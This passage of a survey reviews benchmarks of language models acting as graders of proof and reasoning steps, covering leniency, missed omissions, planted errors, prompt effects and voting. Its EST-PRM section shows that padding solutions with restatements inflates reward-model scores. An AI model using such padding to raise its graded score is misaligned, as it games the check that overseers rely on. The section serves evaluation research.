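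The other error is in Claude Sonnet 4's solution to problem A1 from the 2024 shortlist. The problem asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers. To prove it, write α as m + β, where m is an integer and β is at least 0 and less than 1. Checking n = 2 and n = 3 rules out everything except two branches: m even with β < 1/3, and m odd with β ≥ 2/3.

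Claude's proof covered only the odd branch. It omitted the case of even m with β between 0 and 1/3, so although the answer is correct, the proof fails to exclude infinitely many candidates, such as α = 2.1. For that value, the sums for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 6 and 12, which all meet the condition. The first failure comes at n = 10, where the sum is 111. The annotators also objected that Claude used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which concerns how evenly the multiples of an irrational number spread out, without stating the estimate the proof needed or explaining how to choose n. Seed-OSS marked the step correct.

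To catch either error, a judge has to compare what the argument covers with what it claims, because neither is a miscalculation and the second is an omission.

### Models grading their own proofs

The three models that wrote the solutions also judged them, so the benchmark shows how each model grades its own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5 also passed correct steps more often in its own solutions, though its rate varied less depending on which model wrote the solution.

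Gemini caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, and GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. It is therefore more likely that Gemini's errors are hard for any judge to detect than that Gemini is especially bad at detecting its own. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three judges to catch. As a judge, Claude marked most steps correct regardless of which model wrote them.

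The paper then tests whether grading is easier than solving. For each solution, it compares the share of steps the model got right with the share on which the same model, acting as judge, agreed with the annotators. The second share was higher for nearly all solutions. The paper cites this as a reason for optimism that a judge may not need to be as strong as the model it grades.

This comparison is much too easy on the judge. If 7 of a solution's 10 steps are right, a judge that passes all 10 agrees with the annotators on 7, so its grading score equals the solving score without any checking. If it catches just one of the three errors and raises no false alarms, its grading score is higher than the solving score. Across the benchmark, 58.1% of the steps are right. Llama-3.3-70B's labels match the annotators' on 61.4% of steps, so by this measure it grades better than the three frontier models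 solve, even though it misses nine errors in ten.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, is a better test because it measures judges' accuracy on valid and invalid proofs separately. The same models wrote proofs and judged other models' proofs, on problems at undergraduate and doctoral level. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover at undergraduate level, where the team's automatic verifier accepted 59.0% of its proofs. As a judge, it approved 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GLM-5.2, an open model, was a weaker prover at 44.5% but a better judge, rejecting 66.9% of invalid proofs and approving 82.5% of valid ones.

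So a good judge doesn't have to be the best prover, which supports part of the paper's optimism. The two weakest provers in the study were also among the weakest judges, but skill at proving doesn't guarantee skill at judging, so a developer has to measure a model's grading directly.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

In 2026 the best prompted judges catch most of the errors in olympiad proofs, but many other current models miss half or more. Wang and colleagues ran newer models on the step labels of *Hard2Verify*. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

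| Judge | Wrong steps caught (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8 | 83.9 ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5 | 73.7 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4 | 71.2 ± 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5 | 69.5 ± 3.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55.5 | 69.4 ± 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.6 | 66.5 ± 4.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.4 | 53.8 ± 6.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 in the original study, and Gemini's apparent decline in these figures may come from the change of prompt. Wang and colleagues ask for a list of specific defects, tell the judge to drop any objection it can't state precisely, and count every unlisted step as right, which favours passing steps. With their prompt, gpt-oss-120B also scored lower, at 65.4 compared with 74.6 in the original study.

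GPT-5.4 lost little from the change. It scored 85.3 with the original prompt, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8. One possible reason for the lack of progress is that errors in the labels cause some of the remaining disagreements.

Huang and colleagues found many such errors in the human grades of IMO-GradingBench. They reread proofs that had received full marks from human graders but had been rejected by model judges, which checked each proof in progressively smaller parts. Of GPT-5's 20 rejections, 9 were for critical errors that the human graders had missed, 9 were for minor errors, and 2 were baseless. Gemini 3 Pro was right about a critical error in 8 of its 10 rejections, while 18 of the 20 rejections by the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B were baseless. The review covers few cases, and the reviewers were testing their own method. Still, it suggests that human labels understate the accuracy of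 strong judges, and that correcting the labels would do little to raise the measured accuracy of weak ones.

The size of *Hard2Verify* also limits what its scores can show. GPT-5.4's interval is clearly separate from those of the other single judges, but the order of the next five is uncertain. Scores can also change when a test is repeated, as when three runs of Qwen3.6-27B scored 60.7, 58.0 and 49.3. Scores for verdicts on whole solutions are even less certain, because only 42 solutions are sound and a single verdict changes accuracy on them by 2.4 percentage points.

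The benchmark also applies a single strict standard. A teacher who gives partial credit, or a developer who accepts skipped routine arguments, would count fewer steps as wrong and might rank the judges differently. Finally, the solutions come from 2025 models. If stronger models make subtler mistakes, as the contrast between Claude's errors and Gemini's suggests, a judge will do worse on current proofs than it did on the benchmark.

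### Marking whole proofs

Other tests from 2026 require a verdict or a mark on a complete proof. Kong and colleagues used 888 proofs that experts had checked from beginning to end. The experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix, so that a proof would not fail over a mistake in notation.

GPT-5.5 had the best balanced F1 for valid-or-invalid verdicts, at 76.0, and rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs at its highest thinking setting. It rejected only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on inadequate reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1 by this stricter measure, at 65.1. These proofs are harder to judge than a random sample because the team removed those that an automatic verifier could judge easily.

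Marking a proof is harder than judging whether it is correct, because the judge has to decide how many marks to deduct for an error. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used 48 solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with human-planted errors and expert marks from 0 to 7. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

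Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Given the solution and scheme, single runs of Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3 Pro awarded on average 2.2, 1.7 and 1.4 marks too many out of seven, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash awarded 0.7 too few. The exact ranking means little because the sample covers only six problems, but overmarking by one or two points is another form of the same leniency.

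A reference solution may help more when the judge only has to pass or fail a proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that, on IMO-GradingBench, this kind of grading doesn't require a strong model. In Ospanov and colleagues' test of partial credit, by contrast, some smaller models agreed less with the experts when given the reference and the scheme. These models often made up content instead of following the reference solution.

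### Research-level proofs

A judge grading the proof of a new theorem has no official solution to compare it with, and the proof may run to dozens of pages. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested the same judge on olympiad and research proofs. They ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each item and counted an error as found if any run flagged it, a rule that also produces more false alarms than a single run would. On the olympiad proofs in *Hard2Verify*, the plain judge found about 90% of the wrong steps. On 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed an error, it missed roughly 40% of the known errors. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, some of which may be real mistakes that nobody has reported.

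A smaller test used referees' reports on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, which contained 24 errors. The model acting as judge had to explain each error as well as find it. GPT-5.5, with web search and high thinking effort, found 54% of the errors in a single run, and 76% of its objections matched something the referees had raised. When it first rewrote each proof as separate claims with explicit premises and then checked them one by one, it found 66% of the errors, and the share of its objections that matched the referees' stayed about the same. Without the rewriting step, repeated runs found few of the errors that a single run missed.

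## Tests with planted errors and fine distinctions between steps

Human-annotated solutions contain only the mistakes that models happened to make when writing them. Some kinds of mistake are rare, and the labels usually mark where an error is but not what kind it is, so a judge's score doesn't show which kinds it misses. A researcher who plants an error in a correct solution knows both its location and its kind, and can plant equal numbers of each kind.

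Planting errors also helps when no labelled errors exist, which is why *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) injects known errors into valid reasoning to test a judge of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. *MMErroR* (2026), a test for models that read images, allows only one planted error per solution, because if several errors interacted, it would be unclear which one a model had detected.

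### The nine categories of PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench*, a test with 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. They had GPT-4o introduce a specified type of error into fully correct solutions from PRM800K, sometimes by changing the problem as well, and list the steps that were now wrong. A program discarded outputs with the wrong structure. Five volunteers then checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the alterations to be plausible errors of the intended type. If the unchecked items are similar, up to about 500 in the whole set could be faulty.

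The paper names each category after the ability it tests, so the "non-redundancy" items are the ones with redundant steps.

| Category | What is planted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | A step that adds nothing | Dividing 1.50 by 1,200 a second time |
| Non-circular logic | A step that loops back to an earlier one | Assuming that an expression equals 2 in order to show that it equals 2 |
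| Empirical soundness | A claim that contradicts known facts or the problem | Adding a 10% transaction fee that the problem doesn't mention |
| Step consistency | A contradiction between steps | Using x² = x − 1 after deriving x² = x + 1 |
| Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | Replacing x³ with the cube root of x |
| Confidence invariance | A false claim made with misplaced confidence | "Correcting" the right result, 1,250, to 12,500 |
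| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition | Treating (√(x − 3))² as the absolute value of x − 3, which drops the condition x ≥ 3 and lets in a false solution |
| Deception resistance | A subtly altered claim that looks right | Applying the one-dimensional mean value theorem to a vector-valued function |
| Multi-solution consistency | Nothing | A second correct way to find the price of a pencil |

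The boundaries between categories are loose. The mean value theorem example fits the definition of domain consistency better than that category's own example, which replaces x³ with a cube root and so isn't valid in any domain. Redundant steps are a special case because they can be true. The prompt therefore requires the judge to give each step two scores, one for validity and one for redundancy, each between −1 and +1.

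### What a PRMScore means

PRMScore is the average of two F1 scores, where F1 has its usual meaning, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

PRMScore = ½ × F1 on wrong steps + ½ × F1 on right steps.

About 16% of the steps in PRMBench are wrong. A judge that marks every step correct gets 0 on the wrong steps and about 91 on the right ones, which gives it a PRMScore of about 46. A program that flags 16% of the steps at random gets 50, so scores in the fifties are very poor, even though they look respectable.

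Three human volunteers scored 83.8 on 450 items. Each volunteer covered three of the nine categories, so the human score for each category comes from one person.

### Results for prompted judges

The table gives scores for nine prompted judges. The best model at publication was an experimental Gemini 2.0 with thinking (Gemini-2-Thinking in the paper), which scored 68.8. To save money, Song and colleagues ran o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 items.

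| Judge | PRMScore | Right steps passed (%) | Wrong steps caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Thinking | 68.8 | 89.0 | 49.8 |
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 86.9 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.0 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.6 | 89.2 | 36.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 57.5 | 97.4 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 57.4 | 96.9 | 15.9 |
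| MetaMath-13B | 49.4 | 94.4 | 6.3 |

Going by these rates, the judges' main error is marking wrong steps as correct. Song and colleagues call this a bias towards positive rewards and describe it as milder in the proprietary models than in most trained PRMs.

The counts look different because right steps are about five times as common as wrong ones. Out of 1,000 typical steps, about 158 are wrong. Gemini-2-Thinking misses 79 of these and flags about 93 right steps. GPT-4o misses 66 and flags 144 right ones. More than half of the steps each model flags are therefore labelled as right. On the olympiad proofs in *Hard2Verify*, where 42% of the steps are wrong, even a very lenient judge was mostly correct when it flagged a step. How far a developer can trust a flag depends on how common errors are in the solutions, as well as on the judge.

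Accuracy also varies a great deal by category. The next table leaves out multi-solution consistency, which has no wrong steps.

| Planted fault | GPT-4o: right steps passed | GPT-4o: wrong steps caught | Gemini-2-Thinking: right steps passed | Gemini-2-Thinking: wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 66.5 | 70.4 | 90.9 | 47.1 |
| Circular step | 65.4 | 66.2 | 82.8 | 44.0 |
| False claim | 88.8 | 55.4 | 89.8 | 55.5 |
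| Contradiction | 84.3 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 68.5 |
| Rule from another domain | 81.3 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 77.2 |
| Misplaced confidence | 90.4 | 56.5 | 91.4 | 55.8 |
| Missing condition | 88.8 | 34.7 | 90.5 | 28.0 |
| Deceptive claim | 90.5 | 39.3 | 91.8 | 37.0 |

GPT-4o and Gemini-2-Thinking both catch about four in five misapplied rules but only about a third of the steps with a missing condition. GPT-4o finds more redundant steps than Gemini-2-Thinking, but it also flags a third of the necessary ones.

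The paper concludes that redundancy and circularity are the hardest faults to detect. That is true of the trained PRMs, many of which have no separate output for redundancy, so nothing leads them to reject a step that is true but useless. For the four proprietary judges, missing conditions are slightly harder, with an average PRMScore of 61.6, compared with 62.0 for circular steps and 64.6 for redundant ones. This difference is not visible in the paper's summary, which averages missing conditions with deceptive claims and multi-solution consistency, on which the judges score about 99.

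### Missing conditions in other tests

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found an even wider gap between omissions and other faults. It tested 50 solutions for each type of fault, running its model judges five times on each solution. The judges caught every contradiction in all five runs, but they caught only 42% of the omissions in at least one run. Human readers also found omissions the hardest fault to spot. A reader can notice a contradiction by comparing two statements on the page, but noticing an omission requires working out what should have been there, as with the missing branch in the olympiad proof that Seed-OSS-36B accepted.

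Thinking doesn't reliably close this gap. In PRMBench, o1-mini caught 69.8% of the wrong steps in the false-claim items and DeepSeek-R1 caught 69.0%, both well above GPT-4o. On missing conditions, the two reasoning models caught only 33.1% and 43.7%. These figures come from a few dozen items per category, so the difference between the two models means little, but both did much worse on missing conditions than on false claims. Recomputing a step often exposes a wrong number, but it won't by itself reveal an omission, such as never checking whether x could be negative.

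### Newer models on clinical reasoning

The PRMBench scores are from early 2025 but are still the usual reference. *GPRM* (2026) reports 72.9 for a trained model with only 4B parameters and compares it with GPT-4o, o1-mini and other judges of that period. The trained model scores higher than the best of the original prompted judges, but the comparison doesn't show how today's prompted judges would score.

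*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored recent models on a medical test with a similar design. Language models planted 14 types of error in answers to 6,500 medical questions, and 86 physicians reviewed the changes. Nine of the types come from PRMBench, two of them redefined for clinical use, and five are new, including a deleted safety check and an invented test result. GPT-5.4 had the best PRMScore of the 20 prompted judges, at 75.4, followed by GPT-5.2 at 74.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 73.7. The two groups of smaller open models averaged about 54.

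The strongest judges in this test flagged many right steps as wrong. GPT-5.4 caught 79.0% of the wrong steps but, judging by its PRMScore, also flagged about a quarter of the right steps in the altered solutions. Some weaker judges flagged too many steps and some too few, as small models did on ProcessBench. QwQ-32B caught 85.7% of the wrong steps but passed only 15.9% of the right ones, while Meditron3-8B, a medical model, caught 9.7% and passed 96.4%.

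Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 63.6, but this may partly reflect a different convention for marking errors. It flagged the first wrong step in 67.8% of the altered solutions, but only 41.5% of all the wrong steps. One likely reason is that it follows the error-carried-forward rule, which does not penalize a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. Physicians also disagree about some steps. On a blinded sample, a second independent set of labels matched the first on 84.7% of steps.

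The scores by error type in *MedPRMBench* make it hard to tell which clinical errors the prompted judges miss. Each score covers every step of any solution that contains that type, and many solutions contain two or three types. For its own trained PRM, the paper also reports the share of steps of each type that the model caught, which was 97.5% for steps with an altered quantity but only 53.4% for those with a missing prerequisite, even though the training data included both.

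### Changing the form of a solution but not its correctness

All the tests so far change whether a step is right and measure whether the score changes too. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the form of solutions while keeping their correctness fixed, so any change in the score would be unjustified.

The team had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write five solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems and plant an error in the middle of half the solutions. They then altered the solutions in three ways: adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and inserting phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition". They measured the correlation between a solution's score and its correctness before and after each change. The last three columns of the table show how much the correlation fell.

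| Scorer | Correlation before | Added restatements | Reordering | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

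Surface form clearly affects four of the five trained PRMs, though they respond to different features. The fifth had almost no correlation to begin with, so it could hardly drop. Confident phrases have little effect. Adding neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect of restatements.

Restatements can also raise the score itself. If the solution's score is the mean of its step scores, adding m steps to the original k changes it by

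m / (k + m) × (mean score of the added steps − mean score of the original steps).

If a solution's five steps average 0.6, padding it with two restatements of easy facts that score 0.9 each raises the mean to 0.69, a 14% increase, though the solution is no better. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, padding raised the score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Multiplying the step probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues do, prevents padding from raising the score, because an extra factor below 1 can only lower the product.

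The reordering results are less reliable. Human annotators judged 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions invalid, usually because a step now came before something it relied on. The team removed only 313 of its 5,000 solutions for all reasons combined, fewer than that rate would imply, so some broken solutions probably remain, and a scorer would be right to give them lower scores. But PRMBench provides some independent support for an effect of position. Math-Shepherd and another trained PRM, ReasonEval-7B, caught more wrong steps the later they came in the solution, while the accuracy of the proprietary prompted judges stayed about the same.

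The prompted Llama judge lost almost nothing under any of the changes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the judge is one small model from 2024. Shihab and colleagues included it as a control and warn against treating the result as a general case for prompted judges. They also don't report how often its scores rose, and padding could raise the scores of good and bad solutions equally without changing the correlation.

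### Planted errors compared with natural ones

All these tests are open to the objection that models don't make the errors researchers plant. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for false statements by language models, points out that the planting method determines which errors appear, so results may not carry over to natural failures. *OptArgus* (2026) notes that a model's own output may contain several interacting errors, whereas a planted test has one isolated fault.

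Two of PRMBench's published examples have specific problems. In its example of a contradiction, the altered step begins with "Incorrectly substitute", so a judge could flag it without doing any algebra. The other example asks for a product of cosines, and the altered solution detours into the formula for the sum of two sines. The labels mark the whole detour as wrong, even though the formula is correct and so is a later remark that the detour doesn't help. Gemini-2-Thinking disagreed with the labels on six of that example's 16 steps, and at least three of those disagreements were reasonable. Some of the judges' apparent misses and false alarms in PRMBench are therefore probably defensible.

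Direct comparisons of planted and natural errors give mixed results. *World Models in Words* (2026) trained an image-reading model to prefer physically valid reasoning. The model chose correctly 79% of the time when the invalid alternative contained a planted error and 71% when the error was natural. *DataTrace* (2026) found the opposite pattern when models traced faults in data pipelines. GPT-5 named the right cause for 43% of planted faults and 70% of real ones, although there were only ten real incidents. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets, even though the sets had no fault families in common. Planted errors can closely match natural ones in a narrow task. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction in Language Models* (2025) reports that its planted multiplication errors covered nearly all of those its model made unaided.

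For step grading, the best check on results from planted errors is to score the same models on PRMBench, which plants its errors, and on ProcessBench, which uses natural ones. The two benchmarks rank models similarly, but the gaps between models differ. Among the nine maths-trained PRMs for which *MedPRMBench* lists both scores, the rank correlation works out at about 0.85. Two of these models, Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, score 65.1 and 65.5 on PRMBench. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) gives their ProcessBench scores as 42.1 and 73.5. Among prompted judges, o1-mini similarly leads GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench but by only two on PRMBench.

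Much of the Skywork gap may come from how the two benchmarks turn step grades into scores. PRMBench scores every step separately, so a few false alarms barely lower the score. In ProcessBench, a single false alarm is enough to fail a sound solution. Skywork passes 88.5% of the correct steps in PRMBench, and the Qwen model passes 95.4%. If those rates held in ProcessBench and mistakes were independent, Skywork would pass about 40% of sound solutions of average length and the Qwen model about 70%. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, Skywork actually passes 41.9% of sound solutions and the Qwen model 83.0%.

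## What changes when only the prompt, the sampling or the thinking time changes

A prompted judge's score depends on the model and on the set-up, which includes the instruction, how the grade is read out, the number of replies and the time allowed for thinking. Researchers have varied each part of the set-up while keeping the model and the solutions the same, and some changes moved the score by ten or twenty points.

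### Reasoning before the verdict

Two studies tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on ProcessBench in a total of three set-ups. Gadetsky and colleagues restricted its answer for each step to "+" or "−" and used the token probabilities to locate the first error. Its balanced F1 averaged 37.2 over the four subsets. Zheng and colleagues prompted it to write a critique and then name the first wrong step. It scored 50.5 with one greedy reply and 52.2 with the most common answer out of eight.

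Most of the 13-point gap between the first two scores comes from false alarms. Averaged over the four sets, the model passed 82% of the error-free solutions and located 37% of the first errors with a greedy critique. With token probabilities, it passed 57% and located 28%.

Writing out the reasoning first probably helps, but the set-ups also differ in other ways. With the "+" or "−" prompt, the model grades each step without seeing the later ones, and the formula that turns its probabilities into a verdict penalizes longer solutions more. Measuring how much of the gap is due to reasoning would require a test that changes only whether the model reasons before grading.

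Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found a similar effect outside step grading. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a test of general-purpose assistants. One set-up asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. The share of prompts whose outcome changed was 28.2 percentage points higher with this change than with rerunning the set-ups. The overall score fell by only 4.09 points, presumably because many of the changes cancelled out.

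Papers use "LLM-as-a-judge" both for models that reason before grading and for models whose grades are taken directly from token probabilities. Gadetsky and colleagues use it for their token-probability baseline, so a trained PRM that beats an "LLM-as-a-judge" baseline may have beaten a model that graded without reasoning first.

### An index or a label for every step

*Hard2Verify* tested 23 judges on locating the first error, once with a prompt for the index of that step and once with a prompt for step labels. Balanced F1 was higher with step labels for 12 judges and lower for 11.

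The table shows six of them, with the index-prompt score before the arrow and the label-prompt score after it. The paper doesn't give the share of first errors located with the label prompt, so those six figures are calculated from its published averages of the two accuracies.

| Judge | Sound solutions passed (%) | First errors located (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6 → 85.7 | 62.7 → 67.7 | 69.7 → 75.7 |
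| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4 → 81.0 | 52.5 → 51.3 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52.4 → 90.5 | 39.9 → 42.4 | 45.3 → 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1 → 97.6 | 30.4 → 20.3 | 45.2 → 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 → 97.6 | 12.0 → 6.3 | 21.3 → 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 42.9 → 90.5 | 10.1 → 5.7 | 16.4 → 10.7 |

The paper suggests that labelling every step makes a judge inspect each one more closely, which helps strong judges find errors. That may be true of GPT-5, which located 107 of the 158 first errors with labels and 99 with an index. It doesn't explain the result for Gemini, which located two fewer errors with labels but gained ten points because it passed 34 of the 42 sound solutions instead of 22.

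All six judges passed more of the sound solutions when they gave labels. This may be because the index prompt's instruction to "identify the first incorrect step" hints that there is one, even though the judge can answer −1 if it finds none. The label prompt has no such hint. Without that hint, judges that can find errors do better, but lenient judges become even more lenient.

Khalifa and colleagues found a large effect in the opposite direction. They asked two reasoning models whether solutions from the two hardest parts of ProcessBench contained any mistake, so their F1 scores measure the yes-or-no verdict, not where the error is. On the Omni-MATH part, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 55.5 when it gave only that verdict, 69.0 when it first looked for the index of a wrong step, and 36.6 when it labelled every step, only four points above random guessing. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained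 on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, also did best with the index prompt, but its three scores were much closer together (67.8, 76.6 and 71.4, in the same order).

Khalifa and colleagues used the plain yes-or-no prompt for their main comparison and described it as the best overall, but in their own results the index prompt scored higher for both models on both parts of the benchmark. Their baseline therefore understates what these judges could do without training.

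No read-out is best for every judge, and *Hard2Verify* advises developers to compare prompts for each model they use. Splitting the work further doesn't reliably help either. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), a model divided each proof into steps, judged the steps independently and combined the results, but this did no better than judging the whole proof.

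### Wording and strictness

Khalifa and colleagues report that slight changes to the prompt's wording moved F1 by up to 3 or 4 points. That is much smaller than the effect of the read-out, but larger than the gap between GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B on ProcessBench.

Prompts that set different standards have a much larger effect. Mahdavi and colleagues had a 30B-parameter Qwen3 model judge 204 competition proofs, few of them correct, using several prompts. They took the majority verdict of five replies and standardised the output format so that only the instructions differed. The model's ordinary F1, with correct proofs as the positive class, was 30.9 with a general prompt adapted from ProcessBench and 69.3 with a prompt written for an agent that solves olympiad problems.

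With the general prompt, the judge passed almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it passed were correct. With the olympiad prompt, 58% of the proofs it passed were correct, but it rejected 13% of the correct proofs.

A second test suggests that the olympiad prompt mostly made the judge stricter and did little to help it tell good work from bad. Mahdavi and colleagues took 19 hard problems with numerical answers and collected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. With the general prompt, the judge passed 75% of the solutions with the right answer and about 54% of those with a wrong one, a figure calculated from its precision. With the olympiad prompt, it passed 16% and 8%. Among the solutions it passed, the share with the right answer rose only from 58% to 65%. Some of the solutions it rejected may have reached the right answer by bad reasoning, so those rejections weren't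 necessarily mistakes.

Developers can use this to correct a judge that is too lenient or too harsh, but they need some labelled solutions because they can't tell from a prompt's wording how strict the judge will be.

### Whether the same judge repeats itself

*JudgeSense* (2026) distinguishes between verdicts that change when the same prompt is repeated and verdicts that change when the prompt is reworded. It cites work by Yagubyan in which two judges from one provider graded each question fifty times. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

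*JudgeSense* also cites an objection to such findings: much of the reported sensitivity comes from log-likelihood scoring and rigid answer matching. This could account for some of the problems with token probabilities and boxed indices. It does not explain well the result from Mahdavi and colleagues, who used one output format throughout and found a consistent shift towards strictness.

A stable total score is weak evidence that a judge is consistent. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) ran each of its methods for judging code three times, and the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.006. The paper presents this as a check on prompt sensitivity, but the runs repeated each method without rewording its prompt. Individual verdicts can also change while the total stays the same. In one of Yorke's set-ups, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage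 points higher with new criteria that put accuracy first than with reruns, yet the overall score barely changed.

In all these studies, the judges grade whole answers. The closest evidence for step labels comes from Wang and colleagues, whose three runs of Qwen3.6-27B on *Hard2Verify* differed by up to eleven points, enough to reorder most of the judges in their ranking. Nobody has yet published a version of Yorke's test that measures how often a judge changes its label on the same step.

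### How voting can amplify a bias

Developers often sample several replies from a judge and take the most common verdict. The table compares the score from a single greedy reply (before the arrow) with the score from eight votes (after the arrow) on the MATH part of ProcessBench, using figures from Zheng and colleagues.

| Judge | First errors located (%) | Sound solutions passed (%) | Balanced F1 |
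|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 58.6 → 78.1 | 54.2 → 79.3 | 56.3 → 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 45.3 → 46.3 | 91.9 → 93.1 | 60.7 → 61.8 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 21.9 → 13.0 | 72.2 → 93.3 | 33.6 → 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.6 → 41.9 | 7.9 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 5.1 |

Voting raised the average score across all four sets for 14 of the 17 open models and lowered it for Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

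A majority vote removes random variation and keeps whatever the judge tends to answer. Suppose a lenient judge reads the cosine solution, in which step 2 is wrong, and answers "2" in 30% of its replies and "no error" in the other 70%. Taking a majority vote over eight replies, with ties broken at random, lowers its accuracy from 30% to about 13%. On a sound solution, where the judge also answers "no error" 70% of the time, voting raises its accuracy to about 87%. With voting, Llama-3-70B likewise found fewer errors and passed more sound solutions. Llama-3.1-8B tends to report errors instead, and voting made it pass even fewer sound solutions.

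*Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule for independent votes between two verdicts. Adding votes brings the accuracy arbitrarily close to 100% if a single vote is right more than half the time, and drives it towards zero if a single vote is right less than half the time.

Voting tolerates more wrong replies when the judge answers with a step's index, because the right step only has to be more common than any other single answer. Suppose the right answer is step 2, and a judge gives it in 40% of its replies and spreads the rest evenly over the four other steps and "no error". Each wrong answer then gets only 12%, so voting would usually pick step 2 even though most of the replies are wrong.

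Voting raised QwQ's average over the four sets from 49.1 to 71.5. The model improved on both flawed and sound solutions, so voting must have done more than amplify a tendency toward one verdict. Its wrong answers may have been scattered, and many of its greedy replies may have contained no verdict, a common failure in this model. With one greedy reply, QwQ, the best open judge in the original test, would have done no better than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did with eight votes.

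### Rejecting on a single objection

A majority vote doesn't catch errors that most replies miss. *Hard2Verify* sampled 32 replies from gpt-oss-20B at its lowest thinking setting and took majority votes on each step label, using between 4 and 16 replies at a time. The score hardly changed. Huang and colleagues also found almost no benefit from majority voting on olympiad proofs, but they had more success rejecting a proof as soon as one check found an error.

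If a single check catches an error with probability q, then k independent checks catch it with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k.

The same formula applies to false alarms. A judge that flags 30% of flawed proofs and 3% of sound ones per check would, after eight checks, reject 94% of the flawed proofs and 22% of the sound ones. If it also flagged 30% of sound proofs per check, it would reject 94% of those. The rule therefore suits judges that miss many errors but seldom flag good work. Repeated checks by one model also miss some of the same errors, so extra runs help less than the formula predicts.

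The best version Huang and colleagues tested checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first objection. On a set of 1,000 olympiad proofs, GPT-5-mini rejected 82% of the flawed ones with up to seven such checks per proof, compared with about 66% with one ordinary check, a figure inferred from its published balanced F1. It also passed fewer of the sound proofs, 85% instead of 92%. Huang and colleagues reread 20 of GPT-5-mini's rejections and found that a critical error justified 10 of them, so some of that fall is due to wrong human grades.

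Each additional check can add objections but can't remove earlier ones. Barkallah and colleagues point out that developers can therefore choose the number of checks based on whether a missed error or a false alarm would be worse for them.

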